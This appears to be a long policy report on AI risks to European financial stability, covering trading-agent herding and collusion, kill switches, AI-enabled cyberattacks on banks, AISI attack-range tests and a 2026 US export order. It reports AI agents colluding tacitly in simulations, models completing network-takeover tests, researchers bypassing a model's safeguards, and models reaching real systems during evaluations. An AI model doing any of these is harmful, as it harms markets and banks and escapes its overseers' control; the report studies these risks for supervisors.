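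Identical models with identical information disagreed where agreement mattered most, which complicates the warning from the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee that similar models could react to a shock in the same way. Herding should have been easiest in that case. When the researchers gave each model slightly different private information about the fund, the models formed more similar beliefs and took the same action. Real investors also have different information, so they may move together more closely than the first version of the experiment suggests. This would make a fund safer if all its investors stayed, but put it in serious trouble if they all left.

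The Q-learning agents did not respond to private information. The type of AI therefore mattered at least as much as the number of firms using it. Neither the Mercer survey nor ESMA's presentation shows how many trading systems resemble each type in the simulation. Asking firms how their systems learn would help supervisors assess this risk more than another survey of planned spending.

### From simulations to real markets

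A simulation lets researchers hold everything constant except the thing they want to study. Anand and colleagues could put two kinds of AI in the same fund and attribute the difference to the AI, which nobody could do with investors in a real panic. A simulation can also prove that an outcome is possible. Such experiments showed that AI agents can collude without communicating, which one could reasonably have doubted before.

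But a simulation cannot show how common the outcome will be in real markets. The simulated traders in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's study repeatedly met the same few rivals under stable rules, and Q-learning needs a great many rounds to fill its table. In a real market, competitors come and go, news changes the value of assets, and experimenting costs money. A new firm could also profit by trading aggressively against a cautious group.

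The risk of collusion depends greatly on how firms train their systems. If each firm trains its system on past prices, the system cannot learn how rivals would retaliate, because those prices do not respond to its actions. Collusion by the first route would therefore be difficult before the systems went live. The risk would be higher for firms that trained their systems in simulated markets or kept them learning after launch. It would also be higher for firms that bought systems from the same supplier, since those systems could share learned behaviour.

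There is no well-documented case of AI agents destabilising a major market. The most recent candidate is the crypto-asset crash of 10 October 2025, which ESMA's *TRV Risk Monitor* (2026) examined as an example of structural weaknesses in the crypto market. Crypto exchanges automatically close positions bought with borrowed money when the customer's collateral runs short, which can set off a fire sale without any AI.

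There is better evidence from older forms of automation. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A joint report by the American securities and futures regulators traced the plunge partly to one investor's automated programme, which sold a very large number of futures contracts without regard to price or time. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts, then rapidly resold them to one another. All of these systems followed fairly simple rules, and the plunge did not require any of them to learn or deceive.

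That episode supports Lagarde's concern about speed, but sceptics can fairly argue that markets have long used autonomous software and that the worst episodes have mostly been short. To create a new kind of danger, AI agents would have to be more alike, more influential or harder to stop than existing programs. The surveys suggest that they are not yet that influential. They might become more alike if firms build on the same commercial models. In ESMA's survey, 81% of generative AI uses relied on such models.

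### Market-wide limits and the objections to them

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in a speech at the ECB's forum in Sintra in June 2026 that AI agents could amplify volatility if they responded alike to the same triggers. She has suggested preparing market-wide limits, and according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, the Bank was considering circuit breakers or "kill switches" that could halt trading across the market if faulty AI threatened financial stability. She argued that authorities would have to ask whether each firm uses AI models properly and "whether the system can also observe and contain" what those models do.

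A circuit breaker gives people time to check whether news or a malfunction caused a sharp price movement, and lets buyers return. In the 2010 crash, a five-second pause in the futures market helped stop the fall. Anand and colleagues also mention circuit breakers as a possible way to curb excessive withdrawals by AI investors.

A kill switch disconnects a trading system, which is useful when one firm's software goes wrong. In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes after a faulty software update sent a large number of unintended orders to the market. EU rules already require algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and exchanges to be able to halt trading. Breeden's suggestion adds a limit across many firms and markets.

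According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, the Bank accepted that existing frameworks might not be adequate. ESMA concluded from its survey that existing sector rules seemed fit for purpose, with more detail where necessary, and it issued a supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in February 2026. The two positions are compatible because ESMA was judging the limited uses that firms reported in 2025, while Breeden was asking what would happen if agents took on more.

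Trading halts are harder to enforce where firms trade privately or across many venues. An exchange can stop trading only on its own system, so during a halt firms can still deal privately, and agents may move their orders to another venue with fewer buyers. A market-wide limit would need cooperation among many venues, often in several countries.

Circuit breakers can also encourage the selling they are meant to stop. If traders expect a halt, they have a reason to sell before it begins. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it twice closed the stock market for the day. AI agents that learned the threshold might sell even faster as the market approached it. An authority could make the threshold less predictable, but ordinary investors would then find it harder to know when they could trade.

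A kill switch has a different weakness, because someone has to decide which system is at fault. During herding, many systems may each be making a defensible sale, with none of them at fault. Turning them all off would remove buyers along with sellers. It could also leave a firm with a half-finished trade, such as a purchase without the matching sale meant to limit its risk.

Some companies rely on human approval instead. Chmiel reported that the broker Capital.com had connected AI agents to trading for clients in the Middle East and North Africa, and required two confirmations before any trade. This limits what an agent can do by itself, but the person approving a trade must be able to recognise a bad one. In the ESMA survey, only 17% of respondents reported a complete understanding of AI among their board or senior managers, and 8% reported it among operational staff. Even an expert might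 approve a sale that was sensible for one firm without knowing that a hundred other firms were approving the same sale.

None of these measures would do much about collusion, which need not move prices sharply enough to trigger a halt. Collusion would also be hard to detect, because investigators who suspect a cartel usually look for messages or meetings, and the programmes in the experiment had neither. Supervisors could test for collusion by running firms' trading programmes against one another in a simulated market before the firms use them. They would need access to code that firms guard closely, and would have to repeat the test whenever a programme learned something new.

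## Why does the ESRB treat AI-driven cyberattacks as a systemic risk?

The financial system can cope with cyberattacks as long as few succeed and those that do rarely coincide. The ESRB fears that AI will make successful attacks more common and more likely to coincide, and explained why in a July analytical note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). The ESRB also issued a formal warning that month, and the ECB wrote to significant banks, as Regulation Tomorrow reported in *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

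The note's examples of frontier AI models are Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which the companies at first offered only to selected organisations. The companies had trained the models mainly to write good code, which also made them good at finding weaknesses in code. The ESRB inferred that a model trained specifically to find weaknesses could be even better at it, and that other companies would soon have equally capable models.

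### From software flaws to simultaneous failures

Until recently, finding a serious flaw in widely used commercial software took highly skilled specialists a lot of work, so banks could rate each flaw by its severity, the likelihood of an attack and the harm it could do, then repair the worst first. According to the ESRB, frontier models can find unknown flaws in all major operating systems, including some that people had missed for years. Ranking flaws is much less useful if most of them are urgent.

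Software makers are already fixing far more flaws than before. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Defenders have also relied on having time to fix flaws before attackers can use them. Researchers who find a serious flaw usually tell the software's maker first, and often give it up to 90 days to prepare a patch before going public. Attackers then used to need more time to turn the published flaw into a working attack on a particular firm. The ESRB wrote that current models can reportedly shorten the whole process to well under a day. Even the patch can help attackers by showing them which part of the software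 was weak, and firms that have not installed it remain exposed.

The ESRB also wrote that current models are "reportedly able" to cut the time between the first use of a flaw and widespread automated attacks from weeks to hours. This claim is based on other people's reports of what models can do now, not on measurements of attacks on banks.

More flaws and less time would put pressure on the teams that install patches. Suppose a bank can assess and install 40 urgent patches a week and normally receives 30. If the number rises to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After three months, about 260 patches are waiting, and a new one will wait more than six weeks for its turn. Hiring more staff helps only slowly, because someone has to check how each flaw affects the bank's own systems and whether the patch could break them.

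The bank could save time by skipping the tests. Suppose that testing a patch takes five days and removes a 1% chance that the patch itself causes an outage, and that an attack and an outage would do equal damage. If attackers have a 0.1% chance of using the flaw on any given day, the delay adds about a 0.5% risk of attack, so the bank should test. If the daily chance rises to 1%, the delay adds almost 5%, and the bank should install the patch untested. But a bank that installs 50 untested patches a year has about a 40% chance of causing at least one outage.

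The bank is therefore worse off even if it always makes the right choice. The ESRB gave the 2024 CrowdStrike failure as an example of the damage a bad update can do, citing estimates that it cost the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, more than $5 billion. Banks face a similar choice once an attacker is inside their systems. An automatic shutdown may interrupt services that customers need, while a careful investigation gives the attacker more time.

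These problems are more dangerous because many banks use the same operating systems, cloud services and open source components (software that anyone may use and modify). One flaw could let attackers into all of these banks, and one hurried patch could cause outages at all of them at once. Each bank can patch its own computers but has to wait for its suppliers to repair theirs.

The ESRB calls the pressure from cyberattacks systematic when attackers hit many institutions independently, and systemic when the combined damage impairs the financial system. It worries most about institutions that process payments and settle securities trades, because their users would struggle to replace them. Authorities also have an incomplete view of who depends on whom. DORA requires firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but some firms are exempt, and the registers may omit suppliers' own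 suppliers and open source components.

Repeated disruptions could do lasting damage even if each one was short. People might come to see banks as fragile and move their money elsewhere, including abroad. Banks would also have to spend more and more on security, which would reduce their profits and leave them less able to absorb other shocks.

### How a weak firm can endanger a strong one

Small banks are at a disadvantage because many defence costs are fixed. They may pay about as much as a large bank for a security tool or a specialist, but have fewer customers to spread the cost over. Meanwhile, attackers' costs are falling, so more criminals may now be able to afford advanced attacks. A small bank that was once not worth the effort could become an attractive target.

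Large banks have problems too. Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest annual review found cyber and information technology deficiencies at 92% of the banks it supervises, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. A deficiency can be anything from incomplete paperwork to a serious hole in a bank's defences, so the 92% does not measure how many banks an attacker could break into. But it suggests that few banks are well prepared for faster and more frequent attacks.

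A cyberattack on a weak bank can harm a strong one even if the strong bank's own systems are not attacked. Suppose a small bank owes a large one €200 million today, and an attack stops it from sending payments. The large bank may need that money for its own payments, so it has to borrow at short notice or pay late, which can leave its creditors with the same problem. If several small banks stop paying on the same day, nobody can be sure which firms are short of cash, so banks may hold back payments to protect themselves.

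A loss of customer confidence is a less certain channel for systemic risk. Large banks might gain deposits if customers lost faith only in small banks, but they would lose out if customers began to doubt banks in general. The ESRB suggested that firms extend their existing joint security initiatives to cover frontier models, so that weaker firms do not have to face the threat alone.

### Three imagined attacks

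The note ends with three hypothetical scenarios, which the ESRB intended to help authorities discuss how attacks might develop. The ESRB did not assign them probabilities.

In the mildest scenario, criminals use frontier models to steal from small banks, crypto companies, and other nonbank financial firms. Several crypto companies suffer catastrophic damage, and some go bankrupt. Most banks lose little, but authorities have to step in to handle one failing bank. Customers then move their deposits from small banks to large ones, and rating agencies downgrade the small banks, which raises their borrowing costs.

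In another scenario, intelligence services from a few powerful states gain lasting access to most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months. Payments continue as usual, and the ECB and several national central banks remain convinced that nobody has broken in. The harm comes slowly, as foreign competitors use the stolen information to win business from European banks.

In the most severe scenario, a hostile state attacks payment, clearing and settlement systems at once while spreading false information to frighten the public. It also leaks its AI model so that criminals and activists can join in. The systems' backup arrangements are inadequate, and the EU financial sector suffers severe and lasting damage. Lagarde seemed to have such attackers in mind in November, when she said that "toxic states" might be financing some of them, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified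 Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

Only the attack on payment and settlement systems causes a systemic crisis outright, and it requires the most to go wrong. A state has to be willing to carry it out, intelligence agencies have to misjudge its target, and several backup arrangements have to fail together. The criminal campaign is much easier to imagine, but large banks gain deposits from it. In all three scenarios, European institutions lack proper access to models comparable to the attackers'. The scenarios therefore show what could happen if attackers had frontier AI and defenders did not, which is worse than if both had it.

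### What the 32-step test measured

Lagarde's main evidence of what AI can do was a simulated attack on a company network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built the simulation and named it The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates a human would need about 20 hours to complete them.

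According to the ESRB, models from the end of 2025 completed an average of 34% of the test, or about 11 steps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the source of the ESRB's chart, reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

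The statement that the latest models complete every step is therefore true of their best attempts, but in these tests they failed about half the time or more. The success rates are also imprecise, since three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

A modest success rate may be enough for an attacker, who can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 97%. In a real bank, though, a failed attempt might alert the security team, which could then block the next one. AISI noted that the simulated network lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The network was also small, and the models started with access to it. AISI concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended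 system.

Two months after Lagarde's speech, a harder test partly answered that question. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The network took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

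| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, Constantin reported, a trivial expense for an organised criminal group. The result is strong evidence that badly protected networks are not the only ones AI can break into. But AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping attackers, so a criminal with an ordinary account should find them less useful. Zero Energy is also a simulated company, and an attacker would have to avoid detection by many more systems and people at a large bank.

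The speed of improvement may matter more to banks than any one score. In February AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete reliably, measured in human expert time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier it had estimated eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the 4.7-month trend. The estimates for long tasks are uncertain because they rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more. But a bank that takes two years to replace an old system has to plan for models several doublings ahead of today's.

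### Real attacks so far

It is often hard to tell whether AI was involved in a serious incident at a financial firm. Germany had 733 such incidents in 2025, more than 70% of them at banks and other lenders, according to Sina's *欧洲央行警示AI加剧银行网安风险* (2026), a Chinese news report on an ECB warning. These happened before Mythos existed. In *Improving banks’ resilience to hybrid threats*, the ECB supervisor Anneli Tuominen (2025) also described a sharp rise in the cyberattacks that banks reported, before the models that alarmed the ESRB. Attacks were therefore already increasing for other reasons, so a further rise would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

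The ECB's data on attacks have limits too. *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Gardó, Klaus, Pistorius and Wendelborn, 2026), a special feature by ECB staff in the bank's November financial stability review, uses a database of publicly reported attacks that had a political dimension or hit critical infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), the database leaves out many ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Its rules for inclusion also became broader in February 2023, which may explain part of the increase in recorded attacks since then.

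British officials have given a clearer picture of how AI is changing cyberattacks, though not of its effect on finance in particular. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Experts still had not seen one at the start of November. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents, and one of the tools involved had reportedly been used in an attack on the European Commission.

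The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, using cheap open models and security-testing software. This fits the ESRB's account of lower costs and faster attacks better than its warning about a flood of newly discovered flaws. It also means that a bank can still avoid much of the danger by promptly installing existing patches.

AI models have also got into real-world systems by accident. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so over the summer during security evaluations, mostly by basic methods, Martin reported. These episodes show that the models' abilities extend beyond simulations, although basic methods may not work against a well-run bank. So far, no AI-driven attack appears to have spread from one financial firm through the wider system.

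### Will attackers or defenders gain more?

Attackers and defenders can use the same models, but attackers can usually put them to work sooner. A criminal loses little if an untested tool fails. A bank that lets AI change its payment system must make sure customers can still pay, and regulators require it to test and document changes. It may also have old systems designed with little thought for security, and suppliers that are slow to issue patches. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

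Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, made a similar argument in September, citing the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. A better model may solve an attacker's problem immediately, but a defender may still have to persuade a colleague to switch off an important system for repairs.

The ECB feature adds that cheap AI agents make it easier to launch attacks, while defenders have to pay for the most advanced models and comply with rules on how they use them. EconoTimes reported that by August, four months after Mythos was released, Chinese models had matched it on simpler security tests. These models generally cost much less than American ones, and users can often download and modify them. Only the most advanced models could pass the harder tests, so restricting access to those still delays the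 most capable attacks, but perhaps only by months.

The ESRB expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term. Breeden of the Bank of England, by contrast, described the immediate challenge as maintaining defenders' advantage. The two views may differ little in practice, because a well-run bank can have an advantage over most of its attackers today but be losing it, and a badly run bank may never have had one.

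The ESRB thinks AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in the longer term. Its only stated reason is that earlier technological shifts worked out this way, but there are better ones. Software makers can examine their own code before they sell it, while attackers have to wait for the product. When defenders repair a flaw, the patch protects everyone who installs it, and attackers who found the same flaw have wasted their effort.

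How much this helps depends on how many flaws defenders repair. Suppose a program has 1,000 serious flaws and attackers find ten of them at random. If defenders have repaired 90% of the flaws, there is about a 35% chance that all ten are already fixed. If they have repaired 99%, the chance is about 90%. Attackers need only one working flaw, so the last hundred repairs matter much more than the first few hundred. Defenders would do better if similar AI models tended to find the same flaws first.

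The calculation also assumes that the number of flaws is fixed. Programmers keep writing new code, increasingly with AI, and this may add flaws as fast as others remove them. Some old banking systems may be impossible to repair without replacing them, and patches only help organisations that install them. The attacks that the NCSC described in November succeeded because organisations had left known weaknesses open. Using AI to find more flaws would not have stopped those attacks, but using it to test patches quickly and reliably might have, because firms could then have installed them sooner without risking an outage.

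The long-run argument is therefore plausible, but banks remain vulnerable during the transition, while defenders are still fixing years of accumulated flaws. In November the European Banking Authority, which sets common rules for EU banks, recommended that they detect and contain attacks faster, become better at recovering from them, and share more information, EconoTimes reported. Faster recovery would help banks whether AI favours attackers or defenders, and it would also help after a faulty patch.

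## What happens if Europe loses access to frontier AI models?

If European banks lost access to frontier AI models, they would have to manage without tools they use in their daily work, which would be hardest in the first few days. Their security teams would also lack a tool that attackers and foreign competitors might still have, and this problem would grow over months. Lagarde's example, an American export-control order of June 2026, took two models offline for less than three weeks. There is no record that it disrupted the financial system, but it showed how suddenly access can end.

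### Who supplies the models

In its July note, the ESRB named the French company Mistral as the only prominent AI developer based in the EU. Most of the others are American, and some, including DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba, are Chinese. Europe also hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% in the United States, The Next Web reported in September.

Europeans had trouble getting the best security models even before June. According to the ESRB, Anthropic and OpenAI first gave theirs mainly to American institutions, then to a few other countries outside the EU. Some EU institutions gained access later, but not in every member state. The ESRB thought governments might control such models as dual-use (civilian and military) technology, as they once controlled encryption. The US government had already tried something similar by the time the ESRB published its note.

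### The export-control order of June 2026

The order covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. The two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times (2026) reported, from a copy seen by Bloomberg, that the order was a letter from US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access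 and threatening criminal and civil penalties.

Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws.

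According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American banks. Europe's particular disadvantage began two weeks later, when Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again.

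| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | About 100 approved organisations, as Anthropic restored their access |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding others |

The figure of about 100 comes from press reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The other details are in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which also says that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The remaining limits on Mythos 5 apparently came from Anthropic's selective release, which it was coordinating with the government. According to The Brussels Times, Lagarde said in October that only organisations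 vetted by the US administration could use Mythos 5. A European bank could therefore still lack access to the model even though no export order blocked it.

Some press accounts have confused the companies involved. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) described American action against a pair of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which is wrong if it refers to the June order. The ESRB's note used one model from each company as its examples, which may explain the mistake. In a separate step on 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes that step without naming OpenAI.

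The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips to particular buyers in China, but never to bar every foreigner from a product. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's answer as a release of the model's technology.

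This offers European banks little protection. The models became unavailable the same evening, and no customer sued until 11 days later. The government withdrew the controls a week after that, which left it free to try the same approach again.

### Losing a tool that banks rely on

The ESRB mentioned the suspension in its July note but reported no resulting outage, payment failure or market disturbance. The note's data end on 1 June, so it could have missed small problems. But a serious disruption at a bank would probably have become public by October, and Lagarde would have had good reason to cite it.

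Little happened, largely because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and few banks would put a new model into an important process that quickly. Anthropic's other models also kept working, so customers could return to the one they had used the week before. The June episode therefore showed how fast a government can cut off a model, but not what happens when banks have depended on that model for years.

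The consequences would depend on what the models were used for. A few weeks without AI for internal work such as drafting and translation would mainly be a nuisance. But a bank that used a model to check payments for fraud would have to either hold payments until staff had checked them, which might leave other banks short of cash, or let them through and accept more fraud.

The problem could become systemic if many banks had to find a replacement at once. Suppose one supplier handles half of European banks' AI work and two others handle a quarter each. If the two others can each take on 10% more work, together they can absorb only a tenth of the first supplier's work. Even if every bank had successfully tested a backup contract, the tests would have shown only that one bank could switch while the others kept their existing suppliers.

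A model may also be changed before access is restored. To get Fable 5 released, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding, and those requests went to an older model. A bank that had approved Fable 5 for work on its software would have had to check that it was still suitable.

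### Lacking the defences that others have

A bank can often replace a drafting tool with an older model, but an older model may not find the flaws that an attacker's newer one can. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, though this is a developer's view of its own product. There is some evidence that the June suspension hurt defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but gave no examples.

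European banks would still benefit from patches for flaws that others found in widely used software using Mythos 5. But nobody abroad is likely to check software that the operator of a European payment system wrote for its own use.

This disadvantage builds up over time. If the length of the security tasks models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the newest models would handle tasks about 9% longer than a defender's existing model can after 18 days, and nearly six times as long after a year. A short suspension may still matter if it delays an urgent repair, but permanent exclusion would be far more serious.

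The ESRB also described how losing access could hurt banks even without a successful attack. If investors came to think that Europe lacked defences available elsewhere, they might charge its banks more to borrow or take their business to other countries. For a bank that borrows €100 billion from investors, an extra 0.1 percentage points of interest would cost €100 million a year. The bank would then have less to spend on security, which could worry investors more. The ESRB did not present evidence that this has begun, and investors may find it hard to tell which banks have access to which models.

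Being excluded from one company's model might not matter much if a rival soon offered an equally good one. It would be more dangerous if the US government restricted several companies at once. OpenAI's limited release in June made that more plausible, because the government was influencing access to both companies' newest models in the same week.

### What Europe could do, and at what cost

The quickest remedy would be an agreement that guarantees access for important EU institutions, such as central banks and payment systems. The EU would need to make it with the US government, since a company cannot honour a contract if its government forbids it to. Even a government guarantee might not last. When Lutnick approved the first users of Mythos 5, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported. American officials might also want something in return, and the EU would have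 to decide which of its banks to leave out.

Technical expertise might help Europe get earlier access. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, so American developers sometimes let a foreign public body examine a model early. But the June order still applied to British users.

The ESRB also suggested that the EU's AI Act could address some of its concerns, because the Act covers foreign developers whose models are on the EU market. But the Act does not oblige companies to offer their models in Europe.

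Banks could protect themselves by using several suppliers, but they would have to pay for, secure and test more than one model, and instructions written for one may work badly with another. The protection also depends on the suppliers' nationality. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of a long failure in a given year, and there is a separate 2% chance that the US government cuts off all American models. With two American suppliers, a bank has about a 2.2% chance of losing both. With one American and one European supplier, the chance is about 0.3%, if the European one does not depend on American technology.

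Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer the best protection against a sudden cut-off because a foreign government cannot switch off a copy on a bank's own computers. In Anthropic's tests, one such model, Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. That suggests open models can already do some routine security work, but it does not show that they can replace Mythos 5 on the hardest tasks.

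A bank that runs its own model needs suitable computers and specialist staff, which small banks would find difficult to provide. It also has to check the model for hidden weaknesses, and many banks may be wary of using a Chinese model for security reasons. If the developer stopped publishing new versions, the bank's copy would keep working but gradually fall behind. And if most banks chose the same open model, they would share a new risk.

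Building AI capacity in Europe is the most ambitious remedy and the slowest. Vasques and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* that the European Commission has proposed ways to finance large data centres. These would be expensive to run, since electricity for energy-intensive industries cost more than twice as much in the EU as in the United States last year. They would also need advanced chips, which governments already restrict. Even if a European model weren't the best in the world, it would give banks something to fall back on, though it may not be good enough to defend against the most capable attackers.

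### Does Lagarde want Europe to adopt AI faster?

Lagarde has urged European firms to adopt AI faster while warning them about depending on it. In her November 2025 Bratislava speech, *The transformative power of AI*, she said Europe had missed the chance to be first but could still be a strong "second mover". She argued that its goal should be to use AI throughout the economy, not "to out-build the leading AI models". She cited estimates that AI could add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to Europe's annual productivity growth if it spread like the American digital boom of the late 1990s or electricity in the 1920s.

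Lagarde returned to the subject in Geneva in August, in *Panel remarks about the European economy* (2026). She said euro area firms expected to devote about 9% of their investment to AI in 2026, but national barriers were stopping AI from spreading. Firms feel much more pressure to invest when competitors at home do than when competitors in other EU countries do. Young companies also struggle to raise money to grow. By their tenth year, fast-growing EU companies have raised about half as much as similar ones in San Francisco, and 12% have moved outside the EU. Lagarde called for a company structure valid across the EU and for more integrated capital markets, which could help European AI developers as well as their customers.

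Her position on building models is less consistent. In an April 2025 speech (ECB, 2025), she said Europe could no longer be sure of "frictionless access" to foreign technology and should establish itself at the technological frontier. Seven months later in Bratislava, she prioritized using AI over competing with the leading models. By September 2026, she wanted Europe to build its own AI. The June order gave her a good reason to change her emphasis, though she had already recognized the risk of losing access.

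Lagarde's Bratislava speech already partly addressed the conflict. She wanted Europe to diversify its suppliers, avoid single points of failure and keep a minimum of its own computing capacity. She also called for common standards that let customers move between models. If switching is easy, a bank can use AI widely without tying itself to one company.

The conflict remains in the short term, because firms can adopt a foreign model in months while Europe may need years to build an alternative. The competition that Lagarde hopes will spread AI could also make dependence worse. In research she cited in Geneva, a one-percentage-point rise in the share of domestic competitors that a firm believed were investing in AI raised the firm's own expected AI investment rate by about 0.6 points. More investment is good for productivity, but if the firms all buy from the same few suppliers, it also increases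 their shared exposure to those suppliers.

Slowing adoption would be a costly way to avoid this. Even at the lower estimate of 0.8 points a year, AI would make output per worker about 8% higher after a decade, if the comparison with the digital boom holds. Banks that avoided AI would also face attackers who used it. It would be more sensible to adopt AI first for work that another model or a person could easily take over. Before a bank gives a model a role in payments or security, it should practise working without that model, preferably on the same day as other banks that use the same supplier.

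## What can the ESRB do about a risk it foresees?

The ESRB could recommend that supervisors organise such a joint exercise, but it could not order any bank to take part. It can study a risk, warn about it, and recommend action to the public bodies that have power over firms. In June 2026 it responded to the dangers of frontier AI with a warning, the milder of its two formal instruments.

### The mandate

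*Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010*, which lawmakers have since amended, gives the ESRB its powers. The ESRB's objective is to help prevent or mitigate systemic risks to the EU's financial stability, to avoid "periods of widespread financial distress".

Article 3 requires the ESRB to analyse information, identify and rank systemic risks, warn about the significant ones, recommend remedies and monitor the response. It works with the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. It also coordinates with the International Monetary Fund, the Financial Stability Board (a forum of authorities from the major economies) and relevant bodies in non-EU countries.

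The ESRB's objective makes it responsible for risks that "arise from developments within the financial system", and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is part of that system. On a narrow reading, the ESRB could examine how banks use AI but not a new model that helps criminals attack them. The ESRB evidently reads its mandate more broadly. A threat that starts outside the financial system can become systemic because financial firms share software, owe one another money and depend on their customers' confidence.

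The broad reading has a precedent. In May 2020 the ESRB recommended that authorities ask banks, insurers and some other financial firms to suspend dividends during the pandemic, which also began outside the financial system. The regulation's definition of systemic risk also depends on the harm a disruption could do to the economy, whatever caused the disruption.

### Who decides

The General Board takes the ESRB's decisions and meets at least four times a year. Its voting members are the president and vice-president of the ECB, the governors of the 27 national central banks, a representative of the European Commission, the chairs of the three ESAs, and four people from the ESRB's advisory committees. Central bankers hold 29 of the 37 votes, unless a country sends another authority in place of its governor.

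National supervisors attend without a vote, as does the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, who leads the supervision of significant banks. The EU's cybersecurity agency has no seat, although the Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has one. The board therefore knows a great deal about finance but has to get much of its knowledge of AI from outside.

### Warnings and recommendations

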